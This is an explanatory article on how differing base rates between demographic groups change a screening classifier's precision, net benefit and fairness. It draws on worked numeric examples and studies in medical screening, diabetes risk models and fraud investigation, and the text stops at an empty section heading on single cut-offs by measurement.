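# Group base rates and algorithmic screening: when a classifier helps one group and harms another

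## What does a group's base rate do to a screening classifier's results?

A screening classifier is a rule that sorts many people into those who get a further look and those who do not. Hospitals use such rules to pick mammograms for a second opinion, benefit agencies to choose claims for fraud investigation, and employers to choose applicants to interview. The condition is whatever the classifier looks for, such as an illness, a false claim, or the ability to do a job. The base rate, which doctors call prevalence, is the share of people who have the condition, and it often differs between demographic groups. A classifier that detects the condition equally well in two groups can therefore give very different results in them, and may help one and harm the other.

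Most classifiers consist of a score, a cut-off and a next step. The score is a number for each person, such as a blood measurement or the output of a model trained on past cases. The classifier flags everyone whose score reaches the cut-off, and the next step is whatever then happens to the people it flags. For example, in ScreenTrustCAD, a breast screening study summarised in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, software gave each examination a risk score. Every examination above a preset score went to a consensus conference of radiologists, even if the radiologists who first read it had seen nothing suspicious. Whether a flag is good or bad news for a person depends on the next step, which might be a job interview or a fraud investigation.

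### The four outcomes

Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have the condition, and a classifier flags 80% of those 200 and 10% of the other 800. Each person falls into one of four cells, depending on whether they have the condition and whether the classifier flags them.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 (missed cases) | 720 (true negatives) | 760 |
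| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. The true positive rate, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of people with the condition who are flagged: 160 of 200, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition who are flagged: 80 of 800, or 10%. Medical papers usually give its complement, specificity, which is 90% here. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the condition: 160 of 240, or 67%. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged people who have the condition: 40 of 760, or 5%. Accuracy is the share of all people classified correctly: 880 of 1,000, or 88%.

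The column measures, such as sensitivity and specificity, are calculated among people whose condition is already known. A doctor or caseworker has a flag but no diagnosis. Balayla (2020), in *Prevalence Threshold (ϕe) and the Geometry of Screening Curves*, gives this as the reason predictive values matter more to a clinician than sensitivity and specificity do. A true positive rate of 80% does not mean that a flagged person has an 80% chance of having the condition.

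Three well-known fairness criteria require groups to be equal on measures from this table. Predictive parity means equal precision, error-rate parity means equal true and false positive rates, and selection-rate parity means equal shares flagged. None of these measures includes the good or harm that follows from a flag. Accounting for that also requires the break-even risk, which is how likely a person must be to have the condition for the expected good of acting on them to equal the expected harm.

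### Precision from Bayes' rule

Out of everyone screened, the classifier rightly flags a share equal to the base rate times the true positive rate. It wrongly flags a share equal to one minus the base rate, times the false positive rate. Precision is the first of these as a fraction of the two together:

precision = (base rate × true positive rate) ÷ [(base rate × true positive rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

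Bayes' rule gives the classifier's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct. With a base rate of 2%, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, the classifier rightly flags 0.02 × 0.80 = 1.6% of people and wrongly flags 0.98 × 0.10 = 9.8%, so its precision is 1.6 ÷ 11.4, or 14%. Here is the same classifier, with the same true and false positive rates, in three groups of 1,000 people each.

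| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 20% | Base rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 16 | 160 | 480 |
| Missed cases | 4 | 40 | 120 |
| False positives | 98 | 80 | 40 |
| True negatives | 882 | 720 | 360 |
| Precision | 14% | 67% | 92% |
| False omission rate | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
| Accuracy | 89.8% | 88% | 84% |
| Accuracy of flagging nobody | 98% | 80% | 40% |

In the 2% group, six flags out of seven are wrong, while an unflagged person can be almost certain of not having the condition. In the 60% group, a flag is very likely to be right, but one unflagged person in four has the condition. An unflagged member of the 60% group is therefore more likely to have it (25%) than a flagged member of the 2% group (14%). The most common error also changes from false positives to missed cases. The 2% group has 98 false positives and 4 missed cases, while the 60% group has 40 false positives and 120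 missed cases. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, a paper by tuberculosis researchers, concludes more generally that prevalence determines the absolute numbers of missed cases and of people treated unnecessarily, whatever a test's sensitivity and specificity.

Prenatal screening shows the effect in real patients. Noninvasive prenatal testing examines DNA in a pregnant woman's blood for signs of a chromosomal condition in the fetus, such as trisomy 21, the usual cause of Down syndrome. Trisomy 21 is more common when the mother is older. In *Prenatal diagnostic outcomes and positive predictive values in 1,326 pregnancies*, 140 of the 159 trisomy 21 flags in women 35 and over were correct (88%), compared with 154 of 215 in younger women (72%). For trisomy 18, which is rarer, 70% of flags were correct in the older group and 46% in the younger group. In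 a second cohort, reported in *Causes of discordance between noninvasive prenatal testing and fetal chromosomal status*, the figures for trisomy 21 were 91% and 79%. The figures for trisomy 18 in that cohort were 64% and 50%, but they came from only 50 flagged pregnancies, so the difference could easily be chance.

Bayes' rule allows a rough check on these numbers. The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds of the condition in the group times the ratio of the true to the false positive rate. If the blood test works equally well at every age, the gap in precision implies that the odds of trisomy 21 were about 2.9 times as high among the older women in the first study, and about 2.6 times in the second. Neither study tested that assumption by measuring the two rates separately by age. Clinicians already apply the principle. In *Noninvasive prenatal testing in the general obstetric population*,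 Taneja, Snyder and colleagues (2016) reviewed more than 85,000 tests and charted precision by the mother's age for counselling patients.

### Why precision falls so steeply when the condition is rare

In the running example, the true positive rate is 8 times the false positive rate, so a flag multiplies the odds that a person is a positive by 8 in every group. Odds of 3 to 2 become 12 to 1, while odds of 1 to 49 become only 8 to 49, so a flagged person in the second case is still more likely to be a negative than a positive.

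Halving the base rate reduces precision by a larger proportion when the condition is rare. Going from 60% to 30% lowers precision from 92% to 77%. Going from 2% to 1% cuts it almost in half, from 14% to 7.5%, because true positives drop from 16 to 8 per 1,000 while false positives barely change, from 98 to 99. False positives stay nearly constant because almost everyone lacks the condition at either base rate. Balayla's formula for the slope of the precision curve is equivalent to the true positive rate times the false positive rate, divided by the square of the share flagged. In the running example, one extra percentage point of base rate adds about 6 points of precision at a base rate of 2%, 1.4 points at 20% and 0.3 at 60%.

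Balayla gave the name "prevalence threshold" to the base rate at which this curve bends most sharply:

prevalence threshold = √(false positive rate) ÷ [√(true positive rate) + √(false positive rate)]

For the running example, the prevalence threshold is 0.316 ÷ (0.894 + 0.316), or about 26%. The slope there is exactly 1, so each one-point drop in the base rate lowers precision by more than a point below 26% and by less than a point above it. The curve is smooth, and precision at 26% is still 74%. Balayla's own application overlooks this. For a COVID-19 swab test with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is 9.3%. Because fewer people than that had an active infection at any one time, Balayla inferred that a significant proportion of positive results were false. By the paper's own formula, precision is 91% at a base rate of 9.3% and 83% at 5%, and it falls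 to about half only when the base rate is near 1%. The prevalence threshold shows where precision becomes sensitive to the base rate, but how many flags are wrong depends on the base rate itself.

At low base rates, lowering the false positive rate can improve precision far more than raising the true positive rate. In the group with a 2% base rate, a perfect true positive rate would raise precision only from 14% to 17%, whereas cutting the false positive rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 62%. Breast screening has a very low false positive rate, yet most of its first-stage alarms are still false. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study of 463,094 women, found that radiologists working with AI support recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 and found cancer in 6.7 of them. Their precision was 17.9%, compared with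 14.9% without AI support, even though they recalled only about 3% of the women in whom they found no cancer. But recall is only a first filter, and it raises the base rate for the next examination from around 1% to about 18%. Of the biopsies the radiologists then ordered in the AI-supported group, 64.5% found cancer.

### Why accuracy hides the difference

As the base rate rises in the running example, accuracy falls only from 89.8% to 84%, while precision rises from 14% to 92%. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* gives accuracy as the true positive rate times the base rate, plus specificity times one minus the base rate. Accuracy is therefore an average of the true positive rate and specificity, weighted by the proportions of actual positives and negatives in the group. Since these rates are 80% and 90% here, accuracy always stays between those values.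 It falls as the base rate rises because the true positive rate is lower than specificity, and if the two were equal, accuracy would be the same in every group.

A classifier can be highly accurate and still be less accurate than flagging nobody, which in the 2% group would be right 98% of the time. A famous early example of this "accuracy paradox" is the experimental tornado forecasts of John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, who published his results in 1884. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a reference page from an Australian weather research centre, lists 2,803 forecasts and 51 tornadoes, a base rate of 1.8%. Finley correctly forecast 28 of the tornadoes and gave 72 false alarms, for an accuracy of 96.6%. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, recounts that two months later a critic, G. K. Gilbert, pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have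 scored 98.2%.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a replacement the same year, equal to the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Finley's forecasts score 0.52 and always forecasting "no tornado" scores zero, which is surely the right order. But Peirce's measure does not depend on the base rate, so the running example scores 0.70 in all three groups. Peirce also gave an expression for the average profit per forecast, a forerunner of what medicine now calls net benefit.

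Meehl and Rosen (1955) brought the point to clinical psychology in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, arguing that a test is worth using only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rate alone. By that standard, the classifier in the running example is better than flagging nobody when the base rate is above 11%, and better than flagging everybody when it is below 82%. It therefore meets the standard in the groups with base rates of 20% and 60%, but not in the group with a base rate of 2%.

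That standard is too crude to settle whether the 2% group is better off, because it counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which they are not for a cancer. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) simulates how misleading this can be. At a clinically relevant cut-off, the model that gave every patient their true risk had an accuracy of 41%, while one of the ten wrong models reached 74%. Accuracy reliably favours the true model only when the cut-off is a 50% risk, which makes sense if the two errors matter equally.

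### When the two rates also differ between groups

The running example gives both groups the same true and false positive rates to isolate the effect of the base rate. In practice, these rates often differ between groups too. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined six patterns by which groups can differ and found that only one, label shift, guarantees equal rates. Under label shift, people with the condition have the same distribution of features in every group, as do people without it, and only the proportion with the condition differs. Even then, the rates can differ if the model uses group membership as an input.

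Label shift fails whenever a condition comes in degrees. A doctor diagnoses diabetes when fasting glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L, and a slightly imprecise test will misclassify people close to 7.0 far more often than people well away from it. In a group whose glucose runs lower overall, fewer people have diabetes, and those who do tend to be only just above 7.0. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) simulated this in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. As the base rate fell, the true positive rate fell and specificity rose, each varying by about 30 points. For conditions like this, the running example exaggerates how much precision a low-base-rate group loses and understates the share of its cases that the classifier misses.

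The mix of people in a study also affects a test's measured true positive rate and specificity. In a hypothetical case from Usher-Smith and colleagues, researchers evaluate a test for bacterial infection by comparing clear-cut hospital cases with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and find a true positive rate and a specificity of 97% each. At a base rate of 10%, those rates would give a precision of 78%. In the general population, the same test has a true positive rate of 72% and a specificity of 92%, so its precision at that base rate is 50%.

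Rates can also diverge because a model's scores run higher in one group. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared racial groups on 117 chest X-ray classifiers, each with a single cut-off for everyone. Within each of two hospitals, no classifier was significantly better at ranking one group's images than another's. But the false positive rate differed significantly between groups for 107 of the classifiers in one hospital, by a median of 12 percentage points, and for 54 in the other, by a median of 6. A gap of that size lowers precision most where the condition is rare. If the false positive rate in the running example rose from 10% to 22%, precision would fall from 92% to 85% in the group with a 60% base rate, and from 14% to 7% in the group with a 2% base rate.

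## When is a group better off with the classifier than without it?

Without a classifier, either everyone in a group goes on to the next step or no one does. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give an example of each policy from prostate cancer. Urologists routinely biopsy men with high blood levels of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), but not men with low levels. A classifier helps a group if its average result for that group is better than that of both policies. If it does worse than either one, the group would be better off without it, even if the classifier is accurate and helps other groups.

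### The break-even risk

To compare the policies, give each of the four outcomes a payoff: a for a true positive, b for a false positive, c for a missed case and d for a true negative. The payoffs can be in money, months of life or any other unit. Suppose a person has the condition with probability p. Flagging that person has an expected payoff of pa + (1 − p)b, and leaving them alone has an expected payoff of pc + (1 − p)d. The break-even risk, t, is the probability at which the two are equal:

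ta + (1 − t)b = tc + (1 − t)d

Collecting the terms gives:

t ÷ (1 − t) = (d − b) ÷ (a − c)

Here d − b is the harm of a flag to a person without the condition, and a − c is the benefit of a flag to a person with it. The ratio of harm to benefit, w, is the number of true positives needed to offset one false positive. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. For him w is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or a quarter, so he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

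The break-even risk t depends on how much an intervention helps or hurts, and the predicted risks and outcomes that researchers use to test a classifier don't include that information. For this reason, *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* (Kerr, Brown and colleagues, 2016) warns against choosing t by looking for the value at which a classifier scores best. Vickers and colleagues show how to derive t from the intervention's benefits and harms instead. If a drug lowers a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it, it prevents as much harm as it causes at a heart attack risk of 10%, so t is 10%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, t would be 5%.

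Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, developed this reasoning into a method for doctors. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, point out that the derivation assumes the payoffs don't depend on p. This assumption fails when the "disease" is the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a new blood clot in someone who has already had one, because the clot then counts twice, once in the probability and again in the payoffs. To get the threshold in such cases, they divide the harm of treatment by the relative reduction in risk, as in the heart attack example (1% ÷ 10%).

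### Net benefit

Compared with flagging nobody, a classifier gains a − c for each true positive and loses d − b for each false positive. Nothing changes for the people it leaves unflagged. Dividing the total by a − c and by the number of people screened gives the net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) ÷ number screened

A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 cases in every 100 people with no false positives. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero. Flagging everybody has a net benefit of base rate − w × (1 − base rate), which is above zero only if the base rate is above t. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) proposed plotting net benefit against t, so that people who disagree about t can see the range of t over which a classifier is worth using.

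If t is 20% in the running example, four false positives cancel out one true positive. In the group with a 2% base rate, the classifier finds 16 cases per 1,000 people but also produces 98 false positives, which cancel out 24.5 true positives. Its net benefit is 16 − 24.5 = −8.5 per 1,000 people, or −0.0085 per person.

| Net benefit at t = 20% | Base rate 2% | Base rate 20% | Base rate 60% | Average of the three |
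|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | −0.0085 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everybody | −0.225 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The classifier is the best option only for the 20% group. The 2% group would do better with nobody flagged, and the 60% group with everybody flagged. The average doesn't show this, because the classifier easily beats both alternatives across the three groups combined. Flagging nobody in the 2% group, everybody in the 60% group and using the classifier only in the 20% group would raise the average from 0.20 to 0.21, which is equivalent to about 38 more true positives among the 3,000 people.

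### A test using precision and the false omission rate

Two measures from the four-outcome table are enough to tell whether a classifier helps a group. The classifier beats flagging nobody if its net benefit is above zero, which requires true positives ÷ false positives to exceed t ÷ (1 − t). The first ratio is the odds that a flagged person has the condition, and the second is the odds at break-even, so the classifier beats flagging nobody exactly when its precision is above t.

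Against flagging everybody, the classifier's advantage lies in the people it leaves alone. It spares each true negative the cost of a flag, worth w, and it loses one unit for each missed case. It comes out ahead if w × true negatives exceeds missed cases, or in other words if missed cases ÷ true negatives is below t ÷ (1 − t). The left side is now the odds that an unflagged person has the condition. So the classifier beats both alternatives exactly when:

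false omission rate < t < precision

These limits are 0.5% and 14% in the 2% group, 5% and 67% in the 20% group, and 25% and 92% in the 60% group. The classifier helps a group if t lies between that group's limits. The ranges for the 2% and 60% groups do not overlap, so if both groups have the same break-even risk, at least one of them would be better off without this classifier, whatever that risk is.

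In a prostate cancer example from Vickers and colleagues, 10% of men have high-grade cancer. A test finds 40% of these cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men, so its precision is 31% and its false omission rate is 7%. A doctor willing to do up to ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a t of 10% and should use the test. A doctor with a t of 5% should biopsy all the men, since even those who test negative have a 7% risk.

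A screening programme can calculate its precision from its routine follow-up of the people it flags. To estimate its false omission rate, it must also check some of the people it did not flag.

### The window of base rates

The same test can be put in terms of the base rate. A flag multiplies the group's odds by TPR ÷ FPR, the ratio of the true to the false positive rate, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by (1 − TPR) ÷ (1 − FPR). For a classifier that is better than chance, the group's odds must therefore lie between two limits:

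w ÷ [TPR ÷ FPR] < group's odds < w ÷ [(1 − TPR) ÷ (1 − FPR)]

In the running example at t = 20%, the lower limit is odds of 0.25 ÷ 8 = 0.031, or a base rate of 3%. The upper limit is odds of 0.25 ÷ 0.222 = 1.125, or a base rate of 53%. The classifier helps any group with a base rate between these limits, provided its true and false positive rates in that group are 80% and 10%.

Changing the break-even risk t moves the window, but the odds at the top are always 36 times the odds at the bottom, because that ratio depends only on the classifier's two rates. If the next step were a cheap and harmless blood test with a t of 2%, the window would run from 0.25% to 8.4%. The 2% group would gain from the classifier, and the 20% group would do better with everybody flagged. The odds in the 60% group are 73 times those in the 2% group, so no value of t puts both groups inside the window.

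Pauker and Kassirer called the two ends of the window the "testing" threshold and the "test-treatment" threshold. They advised withholding treatment below the first, treating without testing above the second, and testing only in between. They also counted the risks of the test itself, which narrow the window. Vickers and colleagues account for these risks by asking how many people a doctor would put through a perfect test to find one case, then subtracting one divided by that number from the net benefit. If the answer were 100 for the running example, the window would shrink from 3–53% to about 4–51%.

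If the two kinds of error are equally bad, t is 50% and w is 1. The net benefit is then the share of true positives minus the share of false positives, which equals the classifier's accuracy minus the accuracy of flagging nobody. The classifier's advantage over flagging everybody is its accuracy minus the base rate. So at t = 50%, the test is whether accuracy exceeds both the base rate and one minus the base rate. This is Meehl and Rosen's standard.

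### Whose payoffs count

The derivation assumed that a flag helps people with the condition and hurts people without it. This holds when the flag leads to a biopsy or a course of tablets. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, call such decisions "non-polar", because the patient wants an accurate prediction as much as the doctor does. In a "polar" decision, the person wants a particular prediction whether or not it is accurate.

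Some flags bring a benefit that nearly anyone would want, such as an intensive care bed or a place on a disease management programme. Paulus and Kent call these predictions positively polar. A flag helps even people without the condition (b is above d), so it is not harmful at any level of risk. Every group would do best if everyone were flagged, but the supply is fixed and too small for that, so extra flags for one group mean fewer for another. Credit scoring is similar for loan applicants, who always benefit from a higher rating. The lender bears the loss if the borrower defaults, so a break-even risk exists for the lender but not for the applicant.

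Other flags lead to punishment or coercion, such as quarantine, involuntary commitment or an investigation for child abuse. Paulus and Kent call these negatively polar. Being flagged harms the person whether or not they have the condition, so if we count only the effects on flagged people, every group is better off without the classifier. Calculating a break-even risk for such a classifier requires counting the benefits to other people, such as the abused child or the people an infectious patient would have infected.

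Who receives those gains can change which groups come out ahead. Suppose the running example's classifier picks benefit claims for a fraud investigation in three equally large groups. Stopping one fraud is worth 4 units and investigating one innocent claimant does 1 unit of harm, so t is 20% as before. The three groups share the savings equally, and the calculation leaves out what the fraudsters lose. In the 2% group, the classifier stops 16 frauds per 1,000 people, which saves 64 units, and the group receives about 21 of them. Investigations of 98 innocent members do 98 units of harm, so the group loses about 77 units from the screening of its own members.

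The flags in the other two groups, however, bring the 2% group about 853 units. That group is therefore better off with the whole programme than with none, but it would do better still if the programme screened only the other groups. Because each group receives only a third of the gain from its own flags, the harm of a false positive relative to the group's gain from a true positive triples, to 0.75. The window of base rates in which a group does best with the classifier moves from 3–53% to 9–77%. The 60% group would have done better with everybody flagged if it had kept all the gains, but it now does better with the classifier.

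### Measuring the benefit to each group

Net benefit can rank policies within a group, but it is a poor way to compare groups. Its maximum is the group's base rate, which a classifier reaches only by finding every case with no false alarms. The 60% group's 0.47 and the 20% group's 0.14 are therefore not directly comparable. Kerr and colleagues suggest dividing by the base rate, which gives 78% and 70% of the maximum. Even after this adjustment, flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, although leaving everyone untreated does far more harm where the condition is common.

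Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, deal with this by adding back the burden that each group starts with:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − base rate + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the share of the condition's harm that the next step removes, from 0 for a useless treatment to 1 for a complete cure. A group scores 1 if the condition burdens nobody in it, and 0 if everybody has the condition and nobody gets treatment. When λ = 1, the groups in the running example score 0.98, 0.80 and 0.40 without the classifier, and 0.97, 0.94 and 0.87 with it. The gap between the first and last group shrinks from 0.58 to 0.10, and a small part of that reduction comes from harm to the 2% group.

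Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a British health research database. Their model predicted who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors could refer those people to a programme of diet and exercise. They set t at 15%, following clinical practice with an existing British risk score, and λ at 0.58, the reduction in diabetes reported for one such programme. The table gives results per 10,000 people for the version of the model that used ethnicity. The base rates follow from the scores for referring nobody.

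| Ethnic group | Base rate over five years | Refer nobody | Use the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.0% | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 3.2% | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 4.3% | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 6.2% | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

All four base rates are below 15%, so referring everybody would have been worse than referring nobody, and the relevant comparison is with referring nobody. Every group gained from the classifier, and the groups with the highest base rates gained most. The gap between the White and Asian groups' scores narrowed by 48 per 10,000 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed that gap, but by harming both groups through false positives. A narrower gap is therefore weak evidence of benefit unless each group's score has risen.

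The Asian group lost 32 of its 55 points (interval 16 to 49) when ethnicity was left out of the model, because the model then underestimated Asian people's risk and missed more of their cases. These figures come from only about 10,000 Asian people, 2.1% of the sample, and assume the same t and the same λ for every ethnic group.

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, studied the same choice with US survey data on about 18,000 people and found that including race brought only small average gains. They valued finding one case at 70 times the cost of screening one person, which puts the break-even risk at about 1.5%. Among Asian patients to whom a model without race gave a risk of 1%, about 2% had diabetes, so the model wrongly advised them against screening. It also wrongly recommended screening for some White patients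 whose risk was below the break-even point, and *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) estimates that about 9% of White patients would be screened at an expected net cost. Yet adding race gained the average Asian patient only 0.077 of the cost of one screening and the average White patient 0.016, and the gain for Black and Hispanic patients was close to zero.

When there are enough places to screen everyone who would benefit, a better prediction brings only a small gain. It changes the decision only for people near the break-even risk, and for them the two decisions are almost equally good. Coots and colleagues found that 84% of Asian patients received the same advice from the models with and without race. The gain is larger when places are limited. If the country could screen only the riskier half of its adults, the cut-off would be about 6% while the break-even risk stayed at 1.5%, so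 people who lost their place would miss a screening of real value. Coots and colleagues estimate that the gain to minority patients from including race would then be about ten times as large.

The UK Biobank team also examined the effect of limiting the number of scans, using a model that selected people for lung cancer scans. They had 480,488 participants, set t at 1.5% and λ at 0.20, and compared fifths of the population by the deprivation of the area where people lived. With no limit on scans, the model selected just under 5% of people and every fifth gained. The most deprived fifth gained most, at 5.0 per 10,000, compared with about 1 in the least deprived. The team then capped scans at 3% and at 1% of the population, and varied the cut-offs so that the most deprived fifth received a larger or smaller share of the scans.

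Under the 3% cap, the choice of cut-offs changed the most deprived fifth's score by up to 4.2 per 10,000, but changed the whole population's score by only 0.8. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues describe the overall differences as very small. But a gain of 4.2 in one fifth of the population adds about 0.84 to the overall score. Since the overall score fell by 0.8, the other four fifths must have lost about 1.6, also averaged over the whole population. On these figures, everyone else lost about two units for each unit the most deprived fifth gained. The ratio was slightly higher under the 1% cap. Whether this trade-off is justified is a question of distributive justice, and the team suggests that paying for more scans would avoid it.

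### When the pooled result points the wrong way

The running example showed that a classifier can do better on average and still harm a group. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) shows that the average itself can favour the wrong policy. Its example has two groups of 100,000 people, each with a base rate of 50%, and scores quality of life out of 100. Treatment raises a sick person's score from 34 to 94 in group 1 but only to 79 in group 2. Unnecessary treatment lowers a healthy person's score by 4 points in group 1 and by 3 in group 2. The ratio of harm to benefit is 1 to 15 in both groups, so the break-even risk is 6.25% in both. The model correctly identifies 98% of healthy people and 90% of sick people in group 1, and 98% of both in group 2.

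| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit, model | 0.449 | 0.489 | 0.469 |
| Net benefit, treat everybody | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| Average quality of life, model | 93.96 | 89.02 | 91.49 |
| Average quality of life, treat everybody | 95.00 | 88.00 | 91.50 |

The model does better on pooled net benefit but worse on quality of life. Net benefit is measured in true positives, and a true positive is worth 60 points in group 1 but 45 in group 2. Averaging the two groups' net benefits treats a true positive as worth the same in both. Wang and colleagues compare this to adding up a wine importer's dollar profits from two months in which a dollar bought different amounts of gold.

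The loss is only a hundredth of a point per person, so the example shows that a reversal is possible but not that it matters. By the test from earlier in this section, group 1 does better if everybody gets treatment, because the model's false omission rate in that group is 9.3%, above the break-even risk. The rate in group 2 is 2%, below the break-even risk, so that group does better with the model. Using the better policy for each group gives an average quality of life of 92.01, higher than using either policy for both groups.

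A reversal can happen only if the model beats the alternative in one group and loses to it in another. Wang and colleagues therefore advise checking each group separately first. If the results have opposite signs, they advise calculating how unequal the value of a true positive would have to be between the groups to change the overall verdict. They call this ratio the K-value. In their example it is 1.31, and the actual ratio is slightly higher, at 60 to 45, or 1.33.

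Wang and colleagues also try the method on SCORE2, a European model that predicts a person's ten-year risk of a cardiovascular event. They used published data and a 3% risk threshold for starting cholesterol-lowering treatment. Men had a higher net benefit if everyone was treated (0.0605) than with the model (0.0589), while women had a higher net benefit with the model (0.0324) than if everyone was treated (0.0289). The pooled result favoured the model, with a K-value of 2.16. Trials suggest that the treatment cuts major vascular events by 28% in men and 15% in women. The ratio of these reductions is 1.87, which is below the K-value, so the pooled result stands. It would have changed if the reduction in women had been 12%. The researchers chose the 3% threshold to produce a conflict between the sexes, and say that recalibrating the model would probably remove it.

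Their calculation uses the same break-even risk for men and women. That is a strong assumption if the treatment works almost twice as well in men, because men's break-even risk should then be about half of women's, unless the side effects are also almost twice as bad for men. Groups that differ in how much they gain from treatment will often have different break-even risks, and then even a single net benefit for the whole population is hard to interpret.

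Statisticians disagree about how much evidence should come before any analysis by group. Kerr and colleagues argued in 2016 that groups with different benefits and costs need separate net benefit curves. Their simulated example has two models with almost identical pooled results. At one group's break-even risk of 60%, the pooled curve gave the second model a net benefit of 0.134, slightly below the first model's 0.140. The second model's true net benefit in that group was 0.191, so choosing by the pooled curve would have given the group the worse model.

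Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2017) replied in a letter, *Decision curves, calibration, and subgroups*. According to Wang and colleagues, the letter argued that evidence for different conclusions in different groups should be compelling, and that analysts should start with the whole population because data on subgroups are often thin. Van Calster and Steyerberg also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which accepts the pooled analysis as a reasonable start when the estimates for each group are imprecise. It adds that opposite signs are a warning even then, and that minority groups may deserve a separate check even though they barely affect the pooled result.

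The letter's caution is reasonable because an analyst who tests enough small groups will find some that, by chance, appear to be worse off with the classifier. But it is hard to reconcile with the 2019 guide, in which the same three statisticians say that a decision-maker choosing between reasonable options should generally take the one with the highest expected payoff, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. A demand for compelling evidence is also hardest to meet for small groups. In the running example, a rough calculation suggests that a study would need about 1,200 members of the 2% group to show with 95% confidence that the classifier harms them. If the group made up 2% of the study's participants, the study would need 60,000 people.

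## When does one threshold for everyone serve every group, and when does it not?

A doctor could offer a diabetes test to every patient whose risk of diabetes is at least 1.5%, or to every patient whose body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) is at least 25. Both rules use one cut-off for everyone, but they can affect groups very differently. A BMI of 25 may go with a low risk in one group and a high risk in another, while a risk of 1.5% means the same thing in every group. Under a few conditions, a single cut-off on risk is the best rule for every group, whatever its base rate. A single cut-off on a measurement such as BMI usually isn't, and it can leave a group worse off than it would be with no classifier.

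### One cut-off on risk

A risk score is calibrated within groups if, among the people in any group who get a score of x%, x% have the condition. Take a person with score s. Flagging them finds a case with probability s and produces a false positive with probability 1 − s. Each false positive cancels out t ÷ (1 − t) true positives, where t is the break-even risk. The expected gain from flagging this person, measured in true positives, is therefore:

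gain = s − (1 − s) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (s − t) ÷ (1 − t)

The gain is positive for scores above t and negative for scores below it. A group's net benefit is the sum of the gains from its flagged members, divided by the size of the group, so it is largest when the rule flags every member with a positive gain and none with a negative one. No rule that relies only on the score and group membership, including flagging nobody or flagging everybody, can therefore do better for a group than flagging the members who score above t. The base rate affects how many members score above t, but it does not appear in the formula and does not change the best cut-off.

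The running example shows how much calibration matters. At t = 20%, the best policy was to act on nobody in the 2% group and everybody in the 60% group, and to use the classifier only in the 20% group. A hospital can get all three results from one cut-off if it converts each person's classifier result into the risk it implies for someone in their group, then acts on everyone whose risk is above 20%. It would act on nobody in the 2% group, because even flagged people there have a risk of only 14%, and on everybody in the 60% group, because even unflagged people there have a risk of 25%.

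*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives the same rule for decisions such as whether to detain a defendant before trial. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, a judge should detain only defendants with at least a 50% chance of committing a crime. Detention doesn't help the defendant, so the rule can be best for a group only if that group also benefits from the prevented crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel think this is largely true of violent crime, because most victims know the offender.

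This result identifies only the best use of a given score, and the score may be poor. A score that gives everyone their group's average risk is calibrated, but a hospital using it could only flag everyone in a group or no one in it. As *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) points out, precision and the false omission rate also generally differ between groups under a shared cut-off, even if the score is each person's true risk. Precision differs because the people flagged in some groups are, on average, further above the cut-off.

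### One cut-off on a measurement

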